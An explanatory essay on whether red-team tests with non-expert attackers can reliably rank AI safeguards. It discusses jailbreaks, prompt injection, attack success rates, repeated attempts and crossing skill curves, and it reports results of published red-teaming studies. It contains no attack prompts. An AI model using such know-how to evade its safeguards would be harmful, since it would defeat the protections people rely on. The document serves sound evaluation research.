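# Whether red-team evaluations with non-expert attackers rank safeguards reliably

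## What does it mean to rank safeguards by red-teaming?

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. The term then spread to computer security, and from there to AI. AI developers usually red-team a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, together with its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions.

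Ranking safeguards by red-teaming means having testers attack several safeguards, then using the results to order the safeguards from strongest to weakest. Many of these testers are contractors, students, volunteers or competition entrants with no professional experience of breaking safeguards. The attackers that the safeguards have to stop may be much better at it.

### Safeguards and the attacks on them

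Developers can place a safeguard at several points between a request and a reply. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further until it declines requests for, say, help with a nerve agent. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models. An input filter screens the request before the main model answers, and an output filter screens the answer before or while it reaches the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, and an early version paired an input filter with an output filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers found ways past filters that each saw only part of the exchange, so Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges the answer in the context of the request.

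Developers increasingly combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the security term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. A tester who attacks such a system from outside is ranking the whole combination, and often cannot tell which safeguard stopped a given attempt.

A jailbreak is a technique that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to get past a model's safeguards and obtain an answer the developer meant to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions that the model follows instead of the ones it should obey. Direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions to override those of whoever built the application, overlaps with jailbreaking. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, because the attacker plants the instructions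 in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

Testers who study jailbreaks care most about universal ones, which are single methods that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe and contrasts it with a one-off toxic remark. Each team sets its own threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, require success on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues require answers to all eight of their target questions,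 each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Because these thresholds differ, the two teams' counts of universal jailbreaks are not comparable.

### What testers measure

The commonest measure is the attack success rate. It sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. In practice, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, researchers compute the share of attack *goals* that somebody reached, a goal being one harmful request. Testers can try for the same goal many times, and studies differ in how many tries they allow. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

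1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1% and K is 392, the number of responses per request in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed, the result is 98%.

The number of attempts allowed per goal can reverse a ranking of safeguards. Suppose safeguard X always fails on 20% of the goals and never on the rest, while safeguard Y has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. With one attempt per goal, attackers succeed on 20% of goals against X and 5% against Y, so Y looks four times as strong. With fifty attempts, if one success is enough to count a goal as breached, X stays at 20% and Y rises to 92%, although neither the safeguards nor the attackers' skill has changed. Success rates are therefore close to useless for comparing safeguards unless the number of attempts is reported.

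Time to first success instead measures how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Time is a natural measure when every system can eventually be broken, and the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But when each system has only one recorded time, the result depends a lot on luck.

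Testers can also count universal jailbreaks or estimate the cost of finding one. Timm and colleagues randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from mostly public components and ran them against four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. From these results, they estimated that an attacker with their toolkit would spend, on average, about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, they could give only a lower bound, which FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts at more than $14,000.

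Safeguards that nobody broke all score zero, so they tie in a ranking however much they differ. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, so by that count it ties with Fable 5. Franco (2026) attacked the same two models with an automated attacker that refined its attempts, and counted individual harmful answers. This count separated the models, with 1,620 for Opus 4.8 and 702 for Fable 5.

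### From scores to a ranking

Suppose a developer has four candidate safeguards and asks the same testers to try to achieve the same 50 harmful goals against each one, with the same number of attempts. The figures are invented, and rank 1 is the strongest.

| Safeguard | Goals reached (of 50) | Attack success rate | Rank by success rate | Hours to first universal jailbreak | Rank by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
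| A | 4 | 8% | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 18% | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 30% | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 32 | 64% | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

A ranking doesn't show how far apart safeguards are, so the 12-point gap between B and C counts the same as the 34-point gap between C and D. The two measures also rank B and C in opposite orders, because testers reached fewer goals against B but found a universal jailbreak for it sooner.

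Rank correlation puts a number on how far two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exact reversal. The usual version is Spearman's rho. For each safeguard, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it, then add up the squares. With n safeguards and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the table, d is 0 for A and D and 1 for B and C, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

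With only four safeguards, a rho of 0.8 is not strong evidence that the rankings agree. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those have a rho of at least 0.8 with any given order, so a random order would do as well one time in six. Rho also doesn't show where in the ranking the disagreement falls. If A and B had swapped places instead of B and C, rho would still be 0.8, but a developer looking for the best safeguard would have picked a different one.

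In a real case, Timm and colleagues ran the random attacks and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had composed from the same components. The success rates of the two sets correlated with a rho of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and risk domain. This correlation is high, but the ten combinations come from only two models, Grok and Gemini, and the red-teamer used only the shared components and did not tailor the attacks to a particular model.

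### Three claims that a result may support

An existence claim is simply the claim that a flaw exists. One successful attack proves it, whoever the attacker was. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Existence claims can still have large effects. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a single narrow, alleged jailbreak concerning cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

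An absolute claim is about how much risk remains, for instance how likely a real attacker is to get through and do harm. Red-teaming is poor evidence for such claims. CSET holds that red-teaming, as currently practised on language models, does not quantify risk. The AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may be a bad guide to danger, since the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Absolute figures also depend on who the attacker is. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer than the 7 hours its expert took.

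A relative claim says which of two safeguards is better, and it can be true even when both are ineffective. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for basing such a claim on success rates. First, the quantities behind the rates must be comparable, which the one-attempt and fifty-attempt figures above are not. They liken such mismatched comparisons to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Second, the measurements must track those quantities, which depends among other things on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. The case for non-expert attackers concerns relative claims. According to this argument, ranking safeguards requires only testers who resemble the real attackers, even if the absolute numbers are off.

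### Who the attackers are

Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises and found three kinds of team: hand-picked subject experts, crowds recruited through crowdworking platforms or at live events, and language models set to attack other models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also lists academic groups, firms that sell red-teaming, and public contests with prizes. Human testers range in skill from crowdworkers and students with no special training, to contractors and volunteers screened by an organiser, to professionals who break AI systems for a living. Competition entrants can fall anywhere in that range.

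When ranking safeguards, a non-expert attacker is someone with no professional experience of breaking the kind of safeguard under test, even if they are an expert in another subject. A virologist, for example, can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous and still not know how to get past a filter. OpenAI recruits many of its outside testers for their domain knowledge, and some of them will be non-expert attackers in this sense.

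Automated attackers are hard to place on the same scale. The only skill in FAR.AI's random search is what people built into its components, and the search does not adjust to the target. Franco's attacker does revise its attempts, but without a human expert.

Organisers turn to non-experts because experts are few and the work takes a long time. Anthropic's test of its newest classifier system took an estimated 1,736 hours, about 43 forty-hour weeks for one person, and it covered one system and one area of harm (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A developer comparing four candidates would need four times as many hours. Crowdworkers are available at short notice and in large numbers, and one exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe used them to produce a public collection of 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues also found that crowdsourced teams worked under time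 limits and kept to areas where they could succeed easily, so harder areas might go untested.

A red team's tools matter, as well as who is on the team. In an article on red-teaming tools, CSET imagines a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Lockpicks and rope let the team test the building, while personnel files let it test the staff. A bank that mostly fears con artists learns little from a test of the building, however skilled the team is.

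### Why the order matters

FAR.AI publishes its leaderboard so that the public and policymakers can compare companies, and proposes that governments write its minimum standard into their purchasing rules. It also expects would-be attackers to try other models when one refuses them, so the bottom of the ranking matters as much as the top. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the AI Security Institute's two timings, which came from one test on each of two systems, as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

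Developers compare versions of their own safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four versions of Anthropic's classifiers and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight target questions. They found 0.0187 per thousand queries for the old pair of filters, 0.0089 for the single classifier, 0.0088 for a two-stage cascade and 0.0051 for the production version. The production version, which ranked strongest, also needs the least extra computing, only 3.5% as much as the old pair.

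The order is fragile because the production version's score is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. A second would have raised its rate to 0.0101 and dropped it from first place to third. Discovery times also give a different order. The production version's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first discovery among the four, but the average discovery time was longer for both the cascade (33 hours) and the single classifier.

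The result also depended on who attacked. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, who could earn up to $35,000, found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

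## Why would a ranking need only representative attackers?

An older version of this argument comes from software engineering. Researchers want to know which tools and methods help professional programmers, but they mostly experiment on students, who cost less and are easier to recruit. Feitelson (2015) reviewed studies that compared the two groups and defended the practice in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*. Such experiments usually test whether one approach is better than another, so, Feitelson argued, "it is actually enough that the relative results be representative."

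Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, made the same case for attackers. They had students attack programs with and without VarMerge, a protection that disguises a program's data. They conceded that professional hackers might have been better subjects, but thought their main conclusions still held because "we measure the impact of VarMerge on attack time in a comparative way". *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of ways to help people spot phishing links, similarly concedes that some participants may have guessed what the study was about, but argues that this "does not impact the comparisons" between methods.

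### The premises

Applied to AI safeguards, the argument runs as follows:

1. To estimate how much risk remains, testers must be at least as strong as the real attackers, because weaker testers miss attacks and make the risk look smaller than it is.
2. To rank two safeguards, testers only have to find out which one is better, not how good either is.
3. An error that affects both safeguards alike cancels in the comparison.
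4. If the testers resemble the real attackers, their remaining errors affect both safeguards alike.
5. Therefore such testers put the safeguards in the right order, even if they miss many attacks.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show why an absolute estimate is so demanding. They describe how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of yearly harm, which in simplified notation is

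R = n · h · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here n is the number of serious attempts at misuse per year, h is the expected harm from each success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t. Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers have to spend part of their time getting past them, and the developer uses the red team's results to estimate how much. If the testers need 40 hours where real attackers would need 10, the developer overestimates the delay by 30 hours and underestimates R.

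Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers who are more competent, on average, than the attackers of concern. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The team is deliberately unrepresentative so that any error overstates the risk.

Suppose the slow testers need 40 hours to break safeguard X and 80 to break safeguard Y, while real attackers would need 10 and 20. Both of the testers' risk estimates are wrong, but they still correctly rank Y above X because they take four times as long as real attackers on both.

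*Towards Baselines for Shoulder Surfing on Mobile Authentication* (2017) had amateurs watch people unlock phones, either online or in person, and then try to copy the code. The in-person group did better throughout, but overall both groups ranked the three unlocking methods the same way. The online group copied 32% of PINs, 52% of patterns drawn without visible lines, and 78% of patterns drawn with them, compared with 46%, 73% and 92% for the in-person group. In one of four conditions, however, the order of the two kinds of pattern was reversed for the in-person group. Neither group was expert, so the study doesn't tell us whether amateurs and professionals would also rank the methods the same way.

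The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and the word "representative" makes that premise sound safer than it is. Testers who matched the real attackers in skill, tools and effort would miss attacks only because they are fewer or because the test is short. Even that shortfall can affect safeguards unequally, because the number of attempts alone can reverse a ranking. In practice the testers are often less skilled too, so the premise also requires that the skill they lack would have helped equally against every safeguard.

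VarMerge may be a counterexample. Viticchié and colleagues note that an expert might recognise the protection from traces it leaves in the code and change strategy, though the attack would still take considerable time. Being able to recognise VarMerge doesn't help against an unprotected program, so students who lack that skill may make VarMerge look more effective than it is. The conclusion that VarMerge slows attackers down probably still holds, because it was compared with no protection. A comparison between two protections, one easy for experts to recognise and the other hard, would be much less reliable, and Viticchié and colleagues drew no conclusions about how VarMerge compares with other techniques.

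In one experiment in Feitelson's review, 26 professionals found about twice as many software defects as 36 students, yet the results for three inspection techniques formed almost the same pattern in both groups. The techniques did not differ significantly, though, so there was little order for the students to get wrong. Feitelson concluded that in many studies students ranked the alternatives as professionals did. But in another experiment, which compared two ways of designing a program, undergraduates and junior consultants struggled with the design that suited graduate students and senior consultants better.

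If skill changes which option is better, a comparison among less skilled people can pick the wrong one, however carefully the researchers run it. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018), in *The Price of Using Students*, call this a "reversal effect" and consider it a serious danger in experiments on students. They cite an experiment in which working in pairs helped junior developers and hurt senior ones, and another in which certain standard design patterns mostly hurt students but mostly helped the most experienced professionals.

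### The same argument as a claim about threat models

Chouldechova and colleagues supply the vocabulary to say exactly what the argument has to prove. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability, and they use a threat model to define that quantity. The threat model has three parts, M = (s, D, C):

- s, the success criteria, which define what counts as a harmful answer;
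- D, the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often;
- C, the conditions, which include the attackers' resources, information and constraints.

The last part of the definition is the rule for combining several attempts at one goal. They call the requirement that these quantities be comparable "conceptual coherence."

A developer can meet this requirement with weak testers. It is enough to give the same people the same goals, time and definition of success against each safeguard. Write α_X(C) for the attack success probability of safeguard X under conditions C. The test compares α_X(C_test) with α_Y(C_test), and nothing is incoherent about that. But the developer wants to know what happens under C_real, the conditions of real attacks. The representativeness argument needs the further claim that

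if α_X(C_test) < α_Y(C_test), then α_X(C_real) < α_Y(C_real).

A coherent comparison of safeguards in a test does not establish that the ranking holds for real attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related point about drug trials. A report that more of the treated patients survived describes the trial, and it takes an inference to conclude that the drug would help patients outside it. Likewise, "our contractors got past X less often than Y" describes a test, and extending it to real attackers requires separate evidence. The paper's worked examples concern goals, attempts and judges, so they don't show how much the attackers' skill matters.

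They also warn that using the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained the newer system on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for both. The same problem would arise with human attackers if a developer trained safeguard Y on attacks written by its contractors, then asked those contractors to compare Y with X. Y would do well against the contractors' usual methods but might do no better against anyone else's. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by having their developer train on the red team's attacks only through the routine patching that real attackers would also face.

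In this framework, the goals and conditions of the attacks have to be representative, as well as the testers. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept a comparison between two areas of risk if the goals came from what users actually ask, but not if the people compiling the lists happened to make one harder. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that anyone attacking a model through its developer's service should have a limited number of queries, because the developer can patch the model or ban the user.

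Leaving bans out of an evaluation can distort the ranking. A safeguard that works mainly by getting attackers banned will look weak if testers can fail repeatedly and keep their accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting testers continue, but adding to their recorded time however long it would have taken them to get around each ban.

### Which attackers should the testers represent?

Feitelson observes that researchers often leave their target population undefined. For AI safeguards, that population is hard to define because real attackers seldom disclose what a red team would have to know about them. Wang and colleagues list this information, which includes how many malicious users there are, what they want, what computing resources and access they have, and whether they can probe the model repeatedly.

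*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) used college students who enter hacking contests as stand-ins for real attackers. The researchers accept that these students may behave differently, but say they know of no way to determine a real attacker's state of mind or reason for giving up. An attacker's reason for giving up matters for rankings. If the attackers of concern all give up after 10 hours, a safeguard that takes 20 hours to break protects as well as one that takes 200.

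Job titles are a poor guide to skill. In *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025), students did better than professionals at fixing bugs. Sjøberg and Bergersen report that the correlation between experience and performance across their own studies was only about 0.30, so they recommend measuring skill directly with a test beforehand. An organiser can do that with the testers but not with the real attackers, so can't check that the two groups match in skill.

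Even a precise definition of the attacker can lead evaluators to choose unrepresentative testers. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the area of risk and less than $30,000 to spend. By this definition, a hobbyist who has spent a year jailbreaking chatbots but knows no biology is a novice at biological weapons. Testers chosen because they have never broken a safeguard would not represent that person.

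*SoK* (2020), a survey of software for imitating attackers, describes red teams that gather information about the groups most relevant to a client and mimic their behaviour. This is only a partial answer because somebody must already have observed those groups, and a person planning to misuse a chatbot for the first time may have left no record.

It is better to choose a population of attackers and name it, as Clymer and colleagues do, than to try to discover the true one. The ranking then applies only to that population, for example novices with less than $30,000. Published rankings often omit this qualification. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated network defence, examined three tables that rank defenders. All three used only the simulator's standard attacker, and none was labelled to show this. When the auditors ran one defender against a different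 attacker, its score fell from −136 to −843. They conclude, "A ranking made under one adversary is not evidence about another."

That claim is a little too strong, because the two scores belong to a single defender. They show that its performance depends on the attacker, but not that the order of defenders does. A ranking under one attacker is surely some evidence of the ranking under a similar attacker. If two safeguards keep their order against several very different kinds of attacker, a developer has less need to know which kind they will face.

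### Counting attackers by number or by harm

A representative sample includes attackers in proportion to their numbers, but some attackers are more dangerous than others. A hypothetical population might have 990 novices and 10 experts, each of whom attacks once.

| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of novices | 2% | 6% |
| Success rate of experts | 60% | 20% |
| Expected successes, all attackers | 25.8 | 61.4 |
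| Expected harm, if an expert's success does 100 times the harm of a novice's | 620 | 259 |

X allows fewer successful attacks, but Y allows less harm, and this holds as long as an expert's success does more than about 10 times the harm of a novice's. Counting every success equally would therefore rank the wrong safeguard first, even with a perfectly representative sample. The weights can change the order here only because X is better against novices and Y is better against experts. A safeguard that was better against both groups would rank first under any weighting.

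*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) studies attacks on defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It notes that human attackers in open competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, and that judging by the average attacker can make the success rate misleadingly low.

Viticchié and colleagues hold that a program becomes vulnerable as soon as the first attacker succeeds, and they chose a measure that favours quick attacks even if few people manage them. This is hard to reconcile with their defence of student attackers. If only the first success counts, the outcome depends mainly on the strongest attackers, and a small representative sample will probably contain none of them. A random sample of 15 attackers, the number of students in their experiment, has a 14% chance of including anyone from the top 1%, compared with 95% for a sample of 300.

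The best reply is to narrow the population until every success does roughly the same harm. Clymer and colleagues first require expert evidence that the AI system could not add serious risk except through novices. They then limit their case to novices and assign the same expected harm to each success. Within such a group, it's reasonable to count successful attackers. But a developer who also worries about experts would need a second ranking, made with expert testers, so this reply supports the argument only for novices.

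### When novices use experts' attacks

Narrowing the attacker population to novices works only if novices have to find their own attacks. Clymer and colleagues point out that once a model is public, far more people search for ways past its safeguards. Many mean no harm but may publish what they find. The universal jailbreaks that Clymer and colleagues have in mind are automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, so a novice who copies one attacks about as well as the expert who found it. The AI Security Institute's 10-minute break used an already public jailbreak.

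In the invented example, suppose the experts' successes against X come from a method anyone can copy, and one expert publishes it. The novices' success rate against X rises from 2% to 60%, and the expected number of successes rises from 26 to 600. Y, with 61 expected successes, is now far better, although neither safeguard has changed. AI tools can have the same effect without any publication, because an automated attacker like Franco's lets novices carry out attacks beyond their own skill.

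Clymer and colleagues would respond by testing continuously. Their red team may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with a novice's resources, so that the testers' abilities grow along with those of the people they represent. Their developer patches known weaknesses every 24 hours, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the acceptable level. In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross that level after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would leave enough time. They call the simulation's model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they think this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

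This is a good reply for a developer who monitors a single system, but it is less useful to someone who ranks several safeguards once and can't easily change the choice later. With continuous testing, a safeguard's rank also depends on how fast its developer patches it, which a one-off test hardly measures. A government department that buys a system for two years needs to know how well the safeguards will resist novices two years from now. Today's experts may represent those future novices better than today's novices do.

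## Under what conditions does attacker skill change the order?

Sjøberg and Bergersen's reversal effect, in which a method that helps beginners hurts experts, has a counterpart for safeguards. In a simple model, each safeguard has a curve that gives an attacker's chance of success at each skill level. The order of two safeguards changes wherever their curves cross, so tests with weak and strong attackers will always agree only if the curves never cross.

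### Success as a curve

Let s be an attacker's skill and b a safeguard's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A third number, a, is the steepness, meaning how quickly success rises with skill. The chance that an attack succeeds is

P(success) = logistic(a(s − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b))).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −4 becomes 1.8%. An attacker whose skill equals the difficulty has an input of 0 and so succeeds half the time. The zero point of the skill scale is arbitrary, and a negative skill is simply one below that point.

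A safeguard is steep if a small gain in skill takes an attacker from almost certain failure to almost certain success, as happens when the attack depends on knowing one trick. Skill matters less against a shallow safeguard, where beginners sometimes get lucky and experts often fail.

### Curves that don't cross

Take two safeguards with the same steepness, a = 1, and difficulties of 1 and 2. Their curves have the same shape, but the harder safeguard's curve lies one unit further to the right, so attackers of every skill do worse against it. Averaging over attackers can't undo this. If p(s) is the chance of success at skill s, and f(s) describes how common that skill is among the attackers, the average success rate is

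∫ p(s) f(s) ds.

If one safeguard has a lower p(s) at every skill level s, its average is lower for every possible skill distribution f. A test that used only novices would still rank the safeguards correctly in expectation, even if all the real attackers were experts. This result is stronger than the representativeness argument needs, because the testers don't have to resemble the attackers at all. It requires only that the curves don't cross, so it doesn't depend on the logistic formula.

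Weak testers need more attempts to rank the two safeguards reliably, because when successes are rare, the difference can be hard to tell from chance. Testers with a skill of −2 would get past the safeguards 4.7% and 1.8% of the time, and would need about 200 attempts on each to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. Testers with a skill of 1.5, who would succeed 62% and 38% of the time, would need about 20 on each.

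### Curves that cross

Two logistic curves with different steepness cross exactly once, at the skill

s* = (a_A b_A − a_B b_B) / (a_A − a_B).

Suppose safeguard A has a = 2 and b = 1, while safeguard B has a = 0.5 and b = 2. Their curves cross at s* = (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67, so A is better than B against attackers below that skill and worse against those above it. A novice with a skill of −1 gets past A 1.8% of the time and past B 18% of the time, so a test with such novices would make A look ten times as strong. An expert with a skill of 2 gets past A 88% of the time and past B 50% of the time.

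For a group of such novices and experts, the average depends on the mix:

| Share of experts | Average success against A | Average success against B | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 18% | A |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | A |
| 25% | 23% | 26% | A |
| 50% | 45% | 34% | B |
| 100% | 88% | 50% | B |

The order changes when experts make up about 30% of the group. So the share of experts among testers needs to match the share among real attackers, but only roughly. If 10% of the testers and 25% of the real attackers are experts, the test still ranks A first, even though it underestimates the success rate against A by more than half.

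Testers with the same average skill as the attackers can still produce a different ranking, though. In a group with two novices for every expert, the average skill is 0, and the average success rate is 31% against A and 29% against B, so B ranks higher. If every tester instead had a skill of exactly 0, they would succeed 12% of the time against A and 27% against B, so A would rank higher.

Even a representative panel finds the safeguard that is better on average, which may not be the one that is better in the worst case, as in the earlier example of 990 novices and 10 experts. If 10% of real attackers are experts, A lets through half as many attacks as B, but experts still get past A 88% of the time. A developer will see this only by looking at the experts' results separately.

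A developer who tests only with novices can't detect any of this. A third safeguard, with a = 0.5 and b = 7, would let novices through 1.8% of the time, the same rate as A, but experts would get past it only 8% of the time, compared with 88% for A. To tell the two apart, the developer needs testers at a second level of skill.

Unequal steepness is harmless if the curves cross outside the range of skill between the weakest tester and the strongest attacker of concern. For example, if the steepness values are 1.1 and 1 and the difficulties are 1 and 2, the curves cross at a skill of −9, where attackers succeed about once in 60,000 attempts.

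### The same problem in exams and questionnaires

Researchers who design exams and questionnaires have studied this problem for decades using a statistical theory called item response theory. A test-taker's ability corresponds to the attacker's skill, and each question, or item, has its own difficulty. If all items have the same steepness, the logistic formula above is the Rasch model.

The property that makes rankings independent of the group is called invariant item ordering. Sijtsma and Hemker (1998), in *Nonparametric polytomous IRT models for invariant item ordering*, define it as follows. A set of k items has the property if the items can be numbered so that

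E(X₁ | θ) ≤ E(X₂ | θ) ≤ … ≤ E(X_k | θ) for all θ,

where θ is ability and E(X_i | θ) is the expected score on item i at that ability. Apart from ties, the order is then the same "in all possible subgroups from the population of interest". If the items are safeguards and the scores are breaches, this is what a developer needs in order to rank safeguards with whichever testers are available. Test designers take violations seriously. As Sijtsma and Hemker note, researchers often treat a different order in different gender, ethnic or social groups as a sign that an item is biased.

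Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, warn that researchers often rank items by their difficulty parameters, which gives the wrong order when the curves intersect. In the example above, B has the higher difficulty (2 versus 1) but is much weaker against novices.

They also report that an invariant order is "rarely achieved for the whole set of items". In their example, 759 patients with leg and foot disorders answered 15 questions about climbing stairs, and some of the curves crossed. Five of the six aspects of climbing that the questionnaire covered kept roughly the same order throughout, and the sixth changed places among patients with low scores. Questions about stairs are very different from attacks on AI systems, but a developer who ranks a dozen safeguards should probably also expect a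 few pairs to cross while most keep their order.

Equal steepness guarantees the same order at every skill level only when each attack either succeeds or fails. Sijtsma and Hemker give a counterexample with partial credit, which fits a judge who awards 0 points for a refusal, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a full one. Two safeguards have the same steepness, but attackers can get partial answers more easily from the first and full answers more easily from the second. With Sijtsma and Hemker's numbers, an attacker with a skill of 0 averages 0.55 points against the first safeguard and 0.42 against the second. At a skill of 3, the averages are 1.45 and 1.58, so the first safeguard is worse against the less skilled attacker but better against the more skilled one.

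Averaging over goals can have the same effect. Suppose the steepness is 2 for every goal. One safeguard gives every goal a difficulty of 1, while a second, uneven safeguard gives half the goals a difficulty of −1 and the rest a difficulty of 4. A novice with a skill of −1 reaches 2% of goals against the first safeguard and 25% against the second. An expert with a skill of 2 reaches 88% against the first and 51% against the second. These figures are close to those for A and B, so a safeguard with a shallow overall curve may just protect some goals much better than others.

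### Repeated attempts

Unevenness also explains why the number of attempts can reverse a ranking while skill stays the same, as in the earlier comparison of one attempt with fifty. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance per try of achieving any goal against an even safeguard. Against an uneven one, they have a 50% chance per try for a tenth of the goals and no chance for the rest. After one try at each goal, they would on average have achieved 2% of the goals against the even safeguard and 5% against the uneven one. The order changes at the sixth try, and after 50 tries the figures are 64% and 10%. Testers who give up after five tries would therefore rank the safeguards differently from equally skilled attackers who run a script overnight.

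Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a general law for this growth. "Best-of-N" means that the attacker makes N tries and needs only one to work. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that still haven't fallen is approximately

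[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The success rate on the first try is α/(α + β), so it depends on both parameters. After very many tries, α decides the order. A small α means that many requests are almost unbreakable, which holds the success rate down however long the attacker continues. A safeguard can therefore have the lower success rate at first and, if its α is larger, the higher one later. In an extension of the model, some requests never fall at all, and success levels off below 100%, as it does at 10% in the example.

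Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 responses to each of 159 harmful requests for every combination of attack method, target model and judge. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a crude method that varies the request at random succeeded on fewer requests at first than a specially trained attack model, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the crude method had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

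That reversal is between two attack methods used on one target, whereas a ranking of safeguards compares two targets under one attack. The law covers both cases, because α and β depend on the combination of attacker, target and judge, so changing either the target or the attacker can alter them. The published figures also contain a reversal between targets, which Feng and colleagues don't discuss. Under the random method, their fitted parameters imply a first-try success rate of about 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model from Meta. After 1,000 tries, the measured rates were 92.6% and 97.6%. The fitted curves cross at about 50 tries.

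But this is the only clear case. Three attack methods and two judges give six comparisons of the two targets, and in the other five, the order was the same after 1,000 tries as after one. With the second judge, even the random method left the targets almost level, at 88.6% and 88.0%. The targets are also two different models rather than one model with two safeguards. So although the study is good evidence that the mechanism exists, it is weak evidence about how often it would change a ranking of safeguards.

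Testers can detect such a reversal without making all the attempts. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler extrapolation. That is accurate enough to distinguish a success rate of 93% from one of 75%, but not 88.6% from 88.0%.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) directly compared four open models in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran an automated attack on each model, using 100 harmful requests, and drew either one or 50 responses to each finished attack. Two models had extra protection. One used a defence called Circuit Breakers, and the other's developers had trained it to refuse even after it had begun to comply.

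| Model | Success rate, 1 response | Success rate, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 4% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |

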